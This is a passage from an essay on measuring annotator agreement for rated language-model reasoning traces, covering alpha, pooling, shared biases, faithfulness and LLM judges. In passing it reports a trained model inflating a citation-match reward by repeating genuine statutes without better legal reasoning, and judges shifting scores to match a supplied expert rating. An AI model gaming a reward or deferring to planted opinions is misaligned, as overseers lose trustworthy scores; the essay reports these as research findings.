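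Extra traces usually narrow the interval more than extra annotators do. Doubling the number of traces makes it 29% narrower, while going from three annotators to six, which requires the same number of additional ratings, makes it only 16% narrower. Hughes also found that the usual estimate of alpha tends to be too low in small samples, especially when there are few items. With 64 ratings, the largest bias was nearly 10% for 16 items and four annotators, but about 30% for four items and 16 annotators. Extra annotators are still useful for finding out whether different people agree.

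These figures assume independent traces. Siledar and colleagues' 416 summaries covered 32 products, and an annotator who misread a product's reviews could have misjudged all 13 of its summaries. For data like these, resampling whole products would give an interval that better reflects the uncertainty than resampling summaries would.

ATLAS.ti's *Sample Size and Decision Rules* describes a more conventional calculation from the 2019 edition of Krippendorff's textbook. It finds how many items are needed to limit to 5% the risk of accepting ratings whose true reliability is below a chosen minimum. Two annotators using four equally common labels need 81 items for a minimum of 0.667 and 139 for a minimum of 0.800. Less common labels require more items.

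The number of items needed can grow quickly under Krippendorff's rule of thumb, which calls for enough items that annotators would agree on each label at least five times by chance. If two annotators each rate 5% of traces as 1, the worst score, they will both give a 1 to the same trace by chance once in every 400 traces. Five such agreements would take 2,000 traces. Few studies can annotate that many, so most have little evidence about whether annotators agree on the worst traces, which may be the ones that matter most.

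### Pooling two datasets

Suppose annotators rate equal numbers of traces from two datasets. In each dataset, real differences between traces contribute a variance of 0.25, and the annotators' errors contribute another 0.25. Interval alpha is then 0.25/0.50 = 0.5 for each dataset. The average rating is 2.5 on the harder dataset and 4.0 on the easier one.

If the researchers combine the ratings, the overall average is 3.25, and each dataset's average is 0.75 away from it. This adds 0.75² = 0.5625 to the variance between traces. The annotators' errors are unchanged, so

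$$\alpha = \frac{0.25 + 0.5625}{0.25 + 0.5625 + 0.25} = \frac{0.8125}{1.0625} \approx 0.76$$

The annotators mostly agree that traces from the easier dataset are better, and this agreement raises the pooled alpha even though they are no better at telling apart two traces from the same dataset.

The relevant alpha depends on the paper's claim. If the paper claims that models reason better on the easier dataset, the pooled value makes sense because differences between the datasets matter. If it compares two models within each dataset, the relevant alpha is the within-dataset value of 0.5.

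Averaging the separate alphas avoids this inflation and gives 0.5 here. But an average can obscure a low value, as when alphas of 0.9 and 0.5 average 0.7. Attri and colleagues' first-round average of 0.70 similarly combines 0.79 for faithfulness with 0.61 for specificity, so a finding about specificity has weaker support than an alpha of 0.70 would provide.

Pooling ratings of different qualities can have the same effect as pooling datasets. In *SummEval*, the models' average scores were about 4.7 for factual consistency and fluency, 3.8 for relevance and 3.5 for coherence. Fabbri and colleagues report a single alpha of 0.71 for their experts' final scores. If they computed that alpha from all four sets of scores together, part of it reflects the experts' agreement that the summaries were more fluent than coherent.

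*LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) reports the experts' agreement separately for each quality. It compares each expert with the median of the other two, so its values are not directly comparable with 0.71. The average ordinal alpha was 0.749 for consistency and 0.416 for relevance. A reader who knew only the 0.71 figure would expect the relevance scores to be much more reliable than they are.

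Pooling different types of item may also have raised alpha in *ProactBench*, though by less. Alpha was 0.60, 0.61 and 0.69 for the three types, an average of 0.63, but 0.69 for all the items together. Differences between the types could explain the gap, although each type had only 20 items and the intervals overlap.

### When different people rate different datasets

Pooling is more misleading if each dataset has its own annotators. Suppose the traces in the two datasets above are equally good, but a strict group rates the first and a generous group rates the second. The averages could still be 2.5 and 4.0, and the pooled alpha would still be 0.76. No trace has ratings from both groups, so the calculation treats the difference in strictness as a difference in quality.

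If one annotator from each group had rated every trace, the same difference would have counted as disagreement. Alpha would have been about −0.29.

If a different group of annotators rates each dataset, the two groups may apply different standards even though the members of each group agree with each other. Computing alpha separately for each dataset would not detect this, so a paper could report an alpha of 0.8 for both and still be wrong about which one has the better traces. The simplest remedy is to assign annotators to traces at random across the datasets. If that is impossible, for example because the datasets are in different languages, bilingual annotators could rate some traces from both.

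*Collect, Measure, Repeat* (2023) recommends collecting ratings again at different times and from different groups, then measuring agreement within and between the repetitions.

The cross-replication coefficient of Wong and colleagues is one way to measure whether different groups of annotators give the same items similar ratings. In a perfect replication, people from different groups agree as much as people within a group. If alpha is 0.7 in each group but agreement between the groups is only 0.4, the second group did not replicate the first group's ratings, even though its alpha is the same.

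In *SummEval*, an extreme case, the crowd workers' alpha was a poor guide to how experts would rate the same summaries. Three experts and five crowd workers rated each summary with the same instructions. The crowd workers' alpha was 0.49, higher than the experts' first-round value of 0.41, but the correlation between the average expert score and the average crowd score was close to zero. The crowd workers gave similar scores for all four qualities, and Fabbri and colleagues suggest that the workers' overall impression of a summary influenced each score.

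### Rating the same traces twice

Annotators are also inconsistent with their own earlier labels. *Consistency is Key* (2023) asked 16 crowd workers to label 50 short texts for each of four language tasks, such as deciding whether a message was offensive. They labelled the same texts again two weeks later.

| Task | Agreement with other annotators | Agreement with own earlier label |
|---|---|---|
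| Offensive language | 68.3% | 74.4% |
| Sentiment | 63.6% | 69.2% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 58.6% | 72.6% |
| Whether a word refers to something | 76.2% | 80.5% |
| Overall | 66.7% | 74.2% |

On average, people contradicted themselves about a quarter of the time and each other about a third of the time. The texts were unusually difficult because the researchers had chosen ones that earlier annotators disagreed about, so ordinary texts would probably produce more consistent answers. Still, much of the apparent disagreement between two people may come from each person's own inconsistency.

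Repeated ratings by the same annotator can separate lasting disagreements from momentary ones. Suppose interval alpha is 0.70 between annotators but 0.85 between one person's two ratings of each trace. Differences between traces that the annotators agree on then account for 70% of the variance. About half of the remaining 30% is inconsistency, since 15% of the variance remains even when one person repeats the task. The other 15% comes from stable differences between people, such as how strictly they rate or what they take "complete" to mean. Clearer definitions could reduce these differences but will do little about lapses of attention.

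*Consistency is Key* proposes a similar interpretation for individual texts. If people are consistent with themselves but disagree with each other, the question may be subjective. If they are also inconsistent with themselves, the text may be ambiguous or the annotators careless. The paper's own test did not support this interpretation. Two researchers classified the texts as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, but their classifications did not predict the patterns of agreement. The researchers also agreed poorly with each other. Repeated ratings show how much of the disagreement persists, but the reason for it is harder to establish.

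Very few studies collect repeat ratings from the same annotators. In the paper's search of more than 80,000 publications on computational linguistics, only 56 reported how well annotators agreed with themselves. Most of those repeated the items in the same session, when people may remember their first answer. Two studies compared different gaps between ratings, one up to a few days and the other up to a month, and both found that consistency declined as the gap grew. A paper should therefore say how long its annotators waited between ratings.

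Researchers also need to keep a person's repeated ratings out of the main alpha. Hughes analyses data from two radiologists who each graded 47 scans twice on a scale from 1 to 5. Alpha was 0.979 for the first radiologist's two sets of grades, 0.987 for the second's, and 0.965 for all four sets together. A third of the pairs in that last figure compare two grades from the same radiologist. Without those pairs, alpha would be about 0.956. The difference is small because the radiologists were so consistent. If alpha were 0.85 within annotators and 0.70 between them, including such pairs in the same proportion would raise it from 0.70 to 0.75.

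## Agreement and correctness for coherence, accuracy and completeness

Annotators may give a trace the same score because they all judge it correctly or because they all make the same mistake. Alpha counts both as agreement, so only evidence from outside the ratings can show that they are correct. The amount of such evidence depends on which quality is being rated. A calculator can show whether a sum is right, but no equivalent tool can show whether a trace is coherent.

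### How a shared bias raises alpha

Suppose annotators rate traces for accuracy. Real differences in accuracy give the ratings a variance of 0.7, and random errors add 0.3, so interval alpha is 0.70. Now suppose every annotator also favours longer traces. If length is unrelated to accuracy and the preference adds a variance of 0.2, then

$$\alpha = \frac{0.7 + 0.2}{0.7 + 0.2 + 0.3} = 0.75$$

Alpha rises because all the annotators share a preference, so the effect of that preference looks like a real difference between traces. But the ratings track accuracy less closely. The correlation between a single rating and the score the trace deserves falls from 0.84 to 0.76.

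A bias of the same strength would lower alpha if it differed between annotators, for example if one annotator favoured long traces and another favoured a confident tone.

| Bias | Alpha | Correlation of one rating with the deserved score | Correlation of the average of very many annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.84 | 1 |
| A different one for each annotator | 0.58 | 0.76 | 1 |
| The same one for every annotator | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.88 |

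Single ratings are equally good in the last two rows, yet alpha is 0.17 higher when annotators share the bias. Hiring more annotators cancels out separate biases but not a shared one. Even annotators who scored "accuracy" purely by length could reach an alpha of 0.70.

Researchers can test for this bias by padding some traces with sentences that add nothing, then giving the original and padded versions to different annotators. If the padded versions score higher for accuracy, the annotators are rewarding length, regardless of their alpha.

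### Two consistent panels that barely correlate

The near-zero correlation between the expert and crowd scores in *SummEval* shows that agreement among raters can be a poor guide to correctness. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) looked at each quality separately and tried to find out what the crowd workers had been measuring.

For coherence, the reliability of the panel's average score was 0.79 for the experts and 0.83 for the crowd workers. If the two panels had been measuring the same quality, Spearman's formula would predict a correlation between them of about

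$$\sqrt{0.79 \times 0.83} = 0.81$$

The actual correlation was 0.04. For the other three qualities, it was between 0.006 and 0.072.

Each crowd worker's scores correlated at 0.61 to 0.63 with the average of the other four, so the workers were not scoring at random. The news article being summarized explained 11% to 16% of the variance in their scores. The system that wrote the summary, one of 16, explained only about 1%, no more than chance would produce, whereas it explained 18% to 34% of the variance in the experts' scores. The crowd's scores were therefore no help in comparing systems, even though they were consistent.

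Narayanan also tested two possible explanations, but the cause remains unknown. Length had almost no effect on the crowd's scores. The two panels' overall scores correlated at only 0.07, so the workers had not simply given their overall impression four times, or at least not one the experts shared. The comparison shows that at least one of the two reliable panels was not measuring what the form asked about. It does not prove the experts right, and part of their consistency comes from a second round in which they could see each other's scores.

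### Accuracy: checking steps against calculations and sources

Accuracy is the easiest of the three qualities to check. A program can redo a calculation, a proof checker can test a step written in formal logic, and a reader can look up a fact.

*General Purpose Verification for Chain of Thought Prompting* (2024) compared human judgments with a check of this kind. Eight people judged the steps of traces about school mathematics, common sense and coin flips, and one question was only about whether the arithmetic was correct. A language model also extracted each calculation, and a program recomputed it. The program's verdicts correlated with the human ones, and the paper describes only the correlations for relevance and logical consistency as small. But agreement among the annotators varied widely even for arithmetic. A sum has one right answer, so if two people disagree about it, one of them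 has made a mistake or misread the question. A study can avoid this problem by using a program to check arithmetic and having annotators judge only the steps a program can't check.

People also make mistakes when a test has a known answer. *MM-CoT* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) pairs each picture or video with a set of three-event chains, only one of which is valid. The others either mention something the picture contradicts or link the events implausibly. People chose the valid chain for 87.6% of the single-step picture questions and 79.8% of the multi-step ones, where guessing would give 25%. On the hardest short videos, which had five options, they chose it 68.4% of the time. These are good scores, but the chains are far shorter than most reasoning traces.

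If most readers miss an error, adding annotators makes the majority label less accurate. Suppose a trace contains a subtle invalid step that 80% of readers overlook. One annotator will miss it 80% of the time, while a majority of three will miss it about 90% of the time. Two annotators will agree about the trace 68% of the time, mostly because both miss the step.

Planting errors is a direct way to measure how often this happens. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) inserts exactly one error into each of 42 traces from problems that models had solved correctly. Participants must find the faulty step, then say what is wrong with it, for example an incorrect calculation or a missing step. Asking for the location is useful because someone can give a flawed trace a low score for the wrong reason. Two annotators who both give it a 2 may have objected to different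 steps, and at most one of those steps is the faulty one.

*A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues, 2024) introduced REVEAL, an early dataset of this kind. It rates factual accuracy and logical validity separately, where a single accuracy score would combine them. To check facts, annotators compared a step with up to three paragraphs from Wikipedia. To check logic, they judged whether the step followed from earlier ones, assuming all the facts were true. One of the paper's examples gives Texas a population of 39.53 million and California 39.24 million, and concludes that Texas has more people. The figure for Texas is wrong, but the conclusion follows from it, so the step passes the logic check.

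Even with the evidence in front of them, the annotators reached an alpha of only 0.49 for facts and 0.46 for logic. Higher agreement would still not show that an "unsupported" step is false, because the label means only that none of the retrieved paragraphs backs up the step. If the search finds the wrong paragraphs, all five annotators can agree that a true step is unsupported.

Jacovi and colleagues put 18% of the answers in a separate set because each had at least one step for which fewer than three of the five annotators agreed on a label. This makes the labels in the main set more consistent, but it doesn't show that they are correct. It also removes some of the hardest cases, so a system that does well on the main set may do worse on unfiltered answers.

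### Completeness: deciding in advance what should be there

To judge completeness, annotators must know what an answer should contain. Without a list of required points or a model answer, each annotator relies on their own idea of a complete answer, and agreement shows at most that these ideas are similar.

In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 the facts of 22 freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights and had it reason about how the court would rule. Three senior law students compared its reasoning with that of the judges, which served as the reference answer. They looked for four steps, covering whether the state had interfered with free expression and whether the interference was lawful, legitimate and proportionate. They marked whether each step occurred and then rated how comprehensive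 it was from 1 to 5.

Raina and colleagues describe the analyses as structurally complete but shallow in substance. Nearly every response contained all four steps, so the model would have received almost full marks if raters had checked only whether each step was present.

Such a form would also have produced misleading agreement figures. Pairs of students agreed 97% of the time on whether a step occurred, but the steps occurred in 96% to 100% of responses, depending on the prompt. Students who answered "yes" at those rates without reading the responses would have agreed about 96% or 97% of the time.

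Completeness was also a poor guide to whether the model predicted the ruling correctly. When the prompt described the four steps, average comprehensiveness rose from 3.95 to 4.45, but the share of correct predictions fell from 82% to 77%. That drop is one case out of 22, so the change in prompt may not have affected the predictions.

Even an official answer can be incomplete. *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) discusses a Chinese case about illegal petrol sales in which the reference judgment relies on five provisions of the criminal law. The paper's model left out one of the five but correctly added a provision on fines that the reference lacked. Annotators who counted matches with the reference would agree closely, but none would credit the addition.

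Missing steps are also harder to notice than false ones. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) altered reasoning about 400 moral scenarios with pictures by omitting something, adding a contradiction, or adding an invented detail. Neither people nor models reliably caught the omissions. Omissions were also the most frequent errors that six models made without any tampering. To notice an omission, a reader has to think of the missing consideration unprompted. If every annotator overlooks the same gap, they can all give the trace a 5 for completeness, which counts as perfect agreement in alpha.

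Researchers can guard against this by writing down the required points before anyone sees the traces and having annotators check each trace for them one at a time. The ratings then depend on how good the list is, which a subject expert can review separately.

### Coherence: a property of the text as read

Coherence is different because it is defined partly by how a text reads to people. If ten careful people find that each step of a trace follows clearly from the last, the trace is coherent for readers like them. The fifth premise is therefore strongest for coherence, provided the finding is only about how the text reads. The premise fails when a paper treats coherence as a sign that the reasoning is sound, because an argument can be coherent but unsound, like the one about Texas and California.

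Conversely, a trace may be tiring to follow and full of false statements, yet still reach its answer by a valid route. Many recent models write long traces in which they make mistakes, detect them and change course. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found that such models checked a recent step about 19 times per trace, and that most of the faulty steps played no part in reaching the final answer.

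Annotators need to know whether a mistake that the model corrects two lines later counts against accuracy, and whether backtracking counts against coherence. If the form doesn't cover these cases, annotators who happen to make the same choice will agree with each other, and a second group who all make the opposite choice will agree with each other just as well.

There is also no independent check to consult when two consistent sets of judgments conflict. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* provides an example. It examined places where a model's moral reasoning moved from one ethical framework to another, such as from duties to consequences. Human annotators judged 85 of 90 sampled moves logically justified. For the main results, a language model scored the same kind of move on a scale from 0 to 1. The average for traces written by Llama-3.3-70B was 0.191,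 but the 17.7% of traces with no moves automatically scored 1. The remaining traces must therefore have averaged about 0.02, which means that the scoring model rejected almost every move.

The people nearly always gave a rating of yes, while the model nearly always gave a no. They may have applied different meanings of "justified", with the model perhaps requiring an explicit reason for each move. Agreement within either group doesn't show which meaning the researchers needed.

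### Whether a trace shows how the model reached its answer

A trace is faithful if it reflects the process that produced the answer. Coherence, accuracy and completeness don't measure faithfulness, though readers often assume it, especially when a trace is coherent. A model could settle on an answer first and then write a coherent, accurate and complete argument for it.

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which steps of a trace influence later ones. They took the right answers from counterfactual measurements, which estimate how a later step would have changed if an earlier one had been different. Participants chose the right answer 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. On questions where participants largely agreed, the majority's answer was right only 42% of the time.

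That second figure is the most direct evidence against the fifth premise. The majority did better than individuals, so agreement carried some information, but most of the answers people agreed on were wrong. Participants probably inferred influence from how the text reads, as any reader would, and the model did not use its text that way.

Lee and colleagues reached a similar result by a different method. They mapped how the steps of a trace relate to each other as text, for instance which step draws a conclusion from which. This map did not match measurements of which steps influenced which inside the model. So annotators can agree almost perfectly about the structure of a trace without learning how the model used it. Part of the mismatch may come from the influence measurements, which are still imperfect.

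In some studies, annotators never see the model's working. GPT-5.4 used an average of 1,700 to 3,550 tokens, or word fragments, of hidden reasoning on each of the human rights cases. OpenAI does not release this text, and the short summary it can provide was empty in up to half of the cases. Raina and colleagues therefore had the students rate the reasoning in the final answer. They compare the hidden reasoning to the notes a student makes during an exam. Rating only the final answer is sensible in a study of legal argument, where the published reasons are what counts, but it would be the wrong choice for studying why the model decided as it did.

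### Narrow labels and broad ratings

Agreement varies greatly with what annotators have to decide and who they are.

For *ReasoningFlow*, annotators labelled the role of each step, such as planning, stating a fact or drawing an inference, and the connections between steps. Alpha was 0.885 for roles and 0.919 for connections. The second value is especially high given that only about 2% or 3% of the possible pairs of steps are connected, and rare labels usually lower alpha. But the annotators were four of the paper's authors, two to a trace, and one author had divided the 31 traces into steps for everyone. Outside annotators who had to divide the traces themselves would probably agree less.

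In a study by Hu and colleagues, three annotators with legal training compared two reasoning traces for each of 500 queries and decided whether the first was better, the second was better, or they tied. Alpha was 0.615, below Krippendorff's lower cut-off. The paper also reports that at least two of the three annotators agreed on 96% of the queries, but that higher figure includes queries on which the third annotator disagreed.

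Most of that 96% would occur by chance. With three equally common labels, three annotators can respond in 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways, and only 6 of those use three different labels. So at least two annotators would agree on

$$1 - \frac{6}{27} = 78\%$$

of the queries if all of them guessed, and on more if the labels were not equally common. With only two labels, three annotators always produce a majority, so the figure would be 100% however carelessly they worked.

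The paper reports an alpha of 0.615 and majority agreement on 96% of the queries. If the labels were equally common, that alpha means two annotators gave the same label about 74% of the time. To match both figures, all three must have agreed on about 64% of the queries and two out of three on another 32%, so about a third of the majority verdicts had a dissenter. The annotators judged helpfulness and factual correctness separately, but the paper gives only one alpha, so readers can't tell whether agreement was as good for facts, which an expert could check, as for helpfulness.

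| Study | What annotators decided | Annotators | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacovi and colleagues | Whether a source supports the facts in a step | Five per step, mostly from a pool of 13 | Alpha 0.49 |
| Jacovi and colleagues | Whether a step follows from earlier ones | Five per step, mostly from a pool of 13 | Alpha 0.46 |
| Hu and colleagues | Which of two legal traces is better | Three with legal training | Alpha 0.615 |
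| Lee and colleagues | Which of several roles a step plays | Two authors per trace | Alpha 0.885 |
| Lee and colleagues | Whether and how two steps connect | Two authors per trace | Alpha 0.919 |
| *Beyond Output Correctness* | Whether reasoning about code is correct, in two datasets | Three experts | Fleiss's kappa 0.91 and 0.95 |

The table only partly supports the expectation that annotators agree more on narrow labels, which give them fewer considerations to weigh and let the instructions cover more of the difficult cases. Agreement is among the highest on whether a whole trace is correct, which is a broad question. The annotators in that study had written the guidelines together, so they may have shared an understanding of "correct" that a newcomer would lack. Familiarity with the scheme may explain as much of the difference between these studies as the breadth of the question does.

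Higher agreement on a narrow label can also come at a price. In *ReasoningFlow*, a false inference and a valid one get the same label, because the label describes what the step does and not how well it does it. Suppose a narrow label has a reliability of 0.9, but what it measures correlates at only 0.5 with the quality a researcher cares about. A broad rating has a reliability of 0.6, but what it measures correlates at 0.9 with that quality. If the errors are random, the expected correlations with the quality are

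$$0.5 \times \sqrt{0.9} = 0.47 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.9 \times \sqrt{0.6} = 0.70$$

The broad rating is clearly better, even though its alpha would fail both of the usual cut-offs.

A narrow measure can be a poor substitute for quality, as an experiment by Hu and colleagues shows. During training, they rewarded a model for the share of its legal citations that matched real statutes. This check is largely mechanical, so repeating it should give much the same score. The model's score rose from 0.54 to 0.93, mainly because it cited the same genuine statutes repeatedly. Citations per answer rose from 3.2 to 12.5, while its score for applying the right law barely changed, from 0.667 to 0.669.

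A sensible compromise is to collect several narrow labels and one broad rating. If the narrow labels predict the broad rating well, they probably cover most of what annotators mean by the quality; otherwise, something is missing from the list.

### When the annotators are models

Language models increasingly rate traces alongside people or instead of them. Models trained on similar data may share biases, which raise alpha just as a shared preference for longer traces does.

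*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, another kind of automated judge. The judges agreed with each other more than with the reference labels, and they tended to make the same errors. One decision model's errors were correlated with those of the language models on six of seven sets of ordinal ratings. The paper lists several possible causes, including similar training, overly literal reading and a reluctance to give top scores, but its data can't separate them. Some of the apparent errors may also be cases where the human raters disagreed. Whatever the cause, agreement between two automated judges should not be treated as independent confirmation that a rating is correct.

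In the human rights study, three models from different companies rated the same responses as the law students. The models agreed with one another more than the students did, with an alpha of 0.41, but agreed only weakly with the students. Raina and colleagues call them "reliable but not a valid substitute for human evaluation". "Reliable" overstates their agreement, since 0.41 is well below both of the usual cut-offs.

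A model can also make the same error when judging a trace as when writing one. Some automated judges first write their own solution and then compare the trace with it. If that solution and the trace contain the same mistake, they match, and the judge treats the match as evidence that the trace is correct. *Beyond Output Correctness* examined one such judge and found that in 97.3% of the cases where this method misled the judge, it accepted faulty reasoning.

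A model's agreement with itself is even weaker evidence of correctness. *Rating Roulette* had three models judge three times whether each summary was consistent with its source article. The three models' alphas across their own runs were 0.33, 0.63 and 0.79, so the models did not always repeat their answers. The researchers then removed the randomness in the models' word choice so that each model would give the same rating every time, which makes its self-agreement perfect by design. The table shows how often the models were right, averaged over consistent and inconsistent summaries.

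| Model | Alpha between its own runs | Correct in a single run | Correct by majority of three runs | Correct with randomness off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.33 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.63 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen 3 | 0.79 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

Perfect repeatability made none of the models more accurate. The small declines may be due to chance, but the majority answer from three varying runs did better than the fixed answer every time. The more consistent models were also more accurate here, so self-agreement has some use when comparing models, but forcing a model to agree with itself only hides its uncertainty.

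Consistency across prompts can be just as misleading. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of LLM-based Evaluations under Perturbations*, Chaudhary, Gupta and colleagues (2024) had an early version of Google's Gemini score the *SummEval* summaries with four different prompts, which they treated as four annotators. Alpha was 0.74 for coherence and 0.78 for relevance, compared with 0.56 and 0.41 among the human experts. But when they told the model that an expert had given each summary a rating at the opposite end of the scale from the real one, only 5% of its coherence scores and 3% of its relevance scores stayed the same. The four original prompts had differed in wording and examples, but none had pushed the model towards a particular score.

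### When disagreement is legitimate

So far, disagreement has counted as error, but Narayanan cites work by Barbara Plank, Yixin Nie and others who argue that differences between annotators are often signal rather than noise. If two people can reasonably differ about whether a step is necessary, forcing them to agree makes the data less accurate.

Suppose two experts and two beginners rate traces for completeness, and half of the traces skip an elementary step. The experts don't need the step, so they give every trace a 5. The beginners do need it, so they give a 5 to traces that include it and a 3 to traces that don't. Each rater is perfectly consistent and correctly reports whether the trace contains what they need. Interval alpha is 1 for the two beginners alone but about 0.11 for all four raters, because the experts and beginners differ by two points on half of the traces.

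A team that saw the 0.11 might rewrite the instructions so that a trace can omit elementary steps and still count as complete. Alpha would rise, but only because all raters would now have to apply the experts' standard. That standard suits traces meant for experts, but not those meant for students. The form could specify the reader by asking whether a trace is complete for a first-year student.

*General Purpose Verification for Chain of Thought Prompting* suggests that agreement varied so much because people have different styles of reasoning. That is plausible for relevance, since one person may find a restatement of the problem helpful and another pointless, but much less so for arithmetic, where agreement also varied widely. The paper did not test the idea, and carelessness or unclear instructions would also explain the results.

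The strength of the argument therefore depends on which quality is being rated. It is weakest for accuracy, although experts can disagree about unsettled facts. It applies to completeness until the researchers specify a reader and a purpose, and much less afterwards. It is strongest for coherence, because readers differ in what they find easy to follow.

Low agreement alone doesn't show that a disagreement is legitimate, because careless annotators disagree too. Asking annotators for their reasons helps to distinguish legitimate disagreement from carelessness. The REVEAL annotators had to explain every label in their own words, and Jacovi and colleagues published those explanations along with the disputed answers. If one annotator writes that a step is partly supported because the source gives a different year, and another writes that the year is irrelevant to the question, a reader can see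 what the dispute is about. If the second annotator's explanation gives no sign that they noticed the year, they probably overlooked it.

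## What 0.7 means for averages, model comparisons and automated judges

Alpha describes the reliability of single ratings. The reliability of a study's results also depends on how the study uses those ratings, so an alpha of 0.7 is ample for some uses and too low for others.

### The average of several annotators

Averaging cancels out part of the annotators' errors. Suppose real differences between traces contribute a variance of 0.7 and each annotator's errors add 0.3, so that alpha is 0.7. If three annotators rate every trace, their average keeps the 0.7 but has an error variance of only 0.1. Its reliability is therefore 0.7/0.8 = 0.875. For $k$ annotators,

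$$\text{reliability of the average} = \frac{k\alpha}{1+(k-1)\alpha}$$

Charles Spearman and William Brown each published this formula in 1910, and it carries both their names.

| Reliability of one rating | Average of three | Average of five |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| 0.7 | 0.875 | 0.92 |
| 0.8 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

The AgentAuditor study compared systems on the average of six experts' scores. Its alpha of 0.86 implies a reliability of about 0.97 for those averages, so its data were more reliable than the reported alpha suggests.

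The Spearman–Brown formula is suitable for interval alpha and the intraclass correlation. With ordinal alpha, it gives the approximate reliability of averaged ranks, which may differ slightly from the reliability of averaged scores.

The formula also assumes that the annotators' errors are independent. Discussion between annotators breaks this assumption. In Attri and colleagues' study of review summaries, discussion raised alpha from 0.70 to 0.86. Putting 0.86 into the formula gives 0.95 for the average of three raters, but these raters had already adjusted their scores to each other, so averaging had fewer separate errors left to cancel. The independent first round, with an alpha of 0.70, supports a figure of 0.875, though averaging doesn't reduce any bias the raters share.

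Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, argue that researchers who use averages should report the reliability of those averages. Their example is WordSim-353, a collection of 353 word pairs that 13 people rated for similarity. Studies that use it as a benchmark rely only on the average rating of each pair. They collected two new rounds of 13 ratings per pair and compared the rounds. Alpha was 0.574 for single ratings and 0.940 for averages of 13, close to the 0.946 that the Spearman–Brown formula predicts for the averages.

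A high reliability for the average can hide very unreliable individual ratings, though. If one rating has a reliability of only 0.1, the average of 36 still reaches 0.8. Wong and Paritosh therefore recommend reporting both figures, since the reliability of one rating shows how well the labelling process works and the reliability of the average describes the data people use. They leave open whether the usual cut-offs should apply to averages.

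*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) follows this advice. Seven students read 60 pairs of short stories, each with one story by a reasoning model and one by a model without that training, and chose the better story on five qualities and overall. Alpha averaged 0.07. The intraclass correlation for the five qualities averaged 0.08 for one reader and 0.33 for the average of seven. Averaging helped much more with some qualities than with others:

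| Quality | One reader | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 0.19 | 0.62 |
| Emotion provoked | 0.08 | 0.39 |
| Engagement | 0.06 | 0.31 |
| Authenticity | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Narrative complexity | 0.02 | 0.12 |

If the study had reported only alpha, readers might have dismissed the empathy judgments along with the rest.

The reliability of a single rating is easy to confuse with the reliability of an average. James explains that the intraclass correlation has a separate version for each. Cronbach's alpha, which is a different coefficient from Krippendorff's, describes the reliability of the average when researchers compute it across annotators. If three annotators are equally strict, the same ratings can have a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.70 and a Cronbach's alpha of about 0.875.

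### Comparing two models

Suppose a study compares two models with 50 traces from each. The models answered different problems, three annotators rated every trace, and the variances are 0.7 and 0.3 as before. The squared standard error of the difference between the models' average scores is

$$2\left(\frac{0.7}{50} + \frac{0.3}{50 \times 3}\right) = 0.028 + 0.004 = 0.032$$

The standard error is the square root of the variance, 0.032, or about 0.18 points, so a difference of about 0.35 points would be statistically significant. The annotators' errors account for 0.004 of the variance, or one eighth. The rest depends on which traces were sampled.

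Better annotators would therefore make little difference, while more traces would make a large one:

| Change to the study | Standard error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.18 |
| Annotators make no errors at all | 0.17 |
| Annotators' errors are larger, so that alpha is 0.4 | 0.20 |
| 100 traces per model | 0.13 |
| 150 traces per model, with one annotator per trace | 0.12 |

The design in the bottom row also uses 300 ratings but spreads them over three times as many traces as the original. Researchers would still need several ratings for some traces to compute alpha.

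With an alpha of 0.7, the same ratings can be ample for comparing two models' averages but are much less useful for judging single traces or choosing between two of them. One annotator's errors have a standard deviation of about 0.55 points, so a trace that scores 4 could easily deserve a 3 or a 5. Suppose a developer picks two traces at random and keeps the one that an annotator scored higher. If scores and errors follow a bell curve, the developer will keep the worse trace about 18% of the time, or about 12% of the time when using the average of three annotators' scores.

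Alpha matters more when both models answer the same problems. If differences in problem difficulty make up 0.5 of the 0.7, that part cancels out of the comparison. The standard error then falls to 0.11, and the annotators' errors now account for a third of its square.

These calculations assume that an annotator's errors are unrelated to which model wrote the trace. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, splits the variation in scores into parts for the models, the items, the raters and every combination of these. One part is the variation that arises when raters favour particular models, for example because they like a certain style. More traces don't reduce this part, and the chapter warns that adding items does nothing if the problem is disagreement between raters.

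Even a small lean of this kind can matter. Suppose each annotator's view of the gap between the two models is off by an amount that varies between annotators with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. This would account for only about 2% of the variance in the ratings, so alpha could still be 0.7. But with three annotators it would add 0.03 to the squared standard error, raising the standard error from 0.18 to 0.25.

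In the story study, individual readers preferred the reasoning model's story in 37% to 80% of the pairs. GPT-5 beat the older GPT-4o in at least 99.9% of the samples when the researchers resampled only the pairs, but the result was no longer significant when they also allowed for differences between readers. With GPT-5 on its default setting, for instance, the 95% interval around its 60% share of the votes ran from 43% to 78%.

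### Random errors and patterns

Some researchers use human ratings to train a model, often an automated judge. Reidsma and Carletta (2008), in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, simulated how disagreement in the ratings affects such models, to test the belief that an agreement of 0.8 guarantees that data are fit for use.

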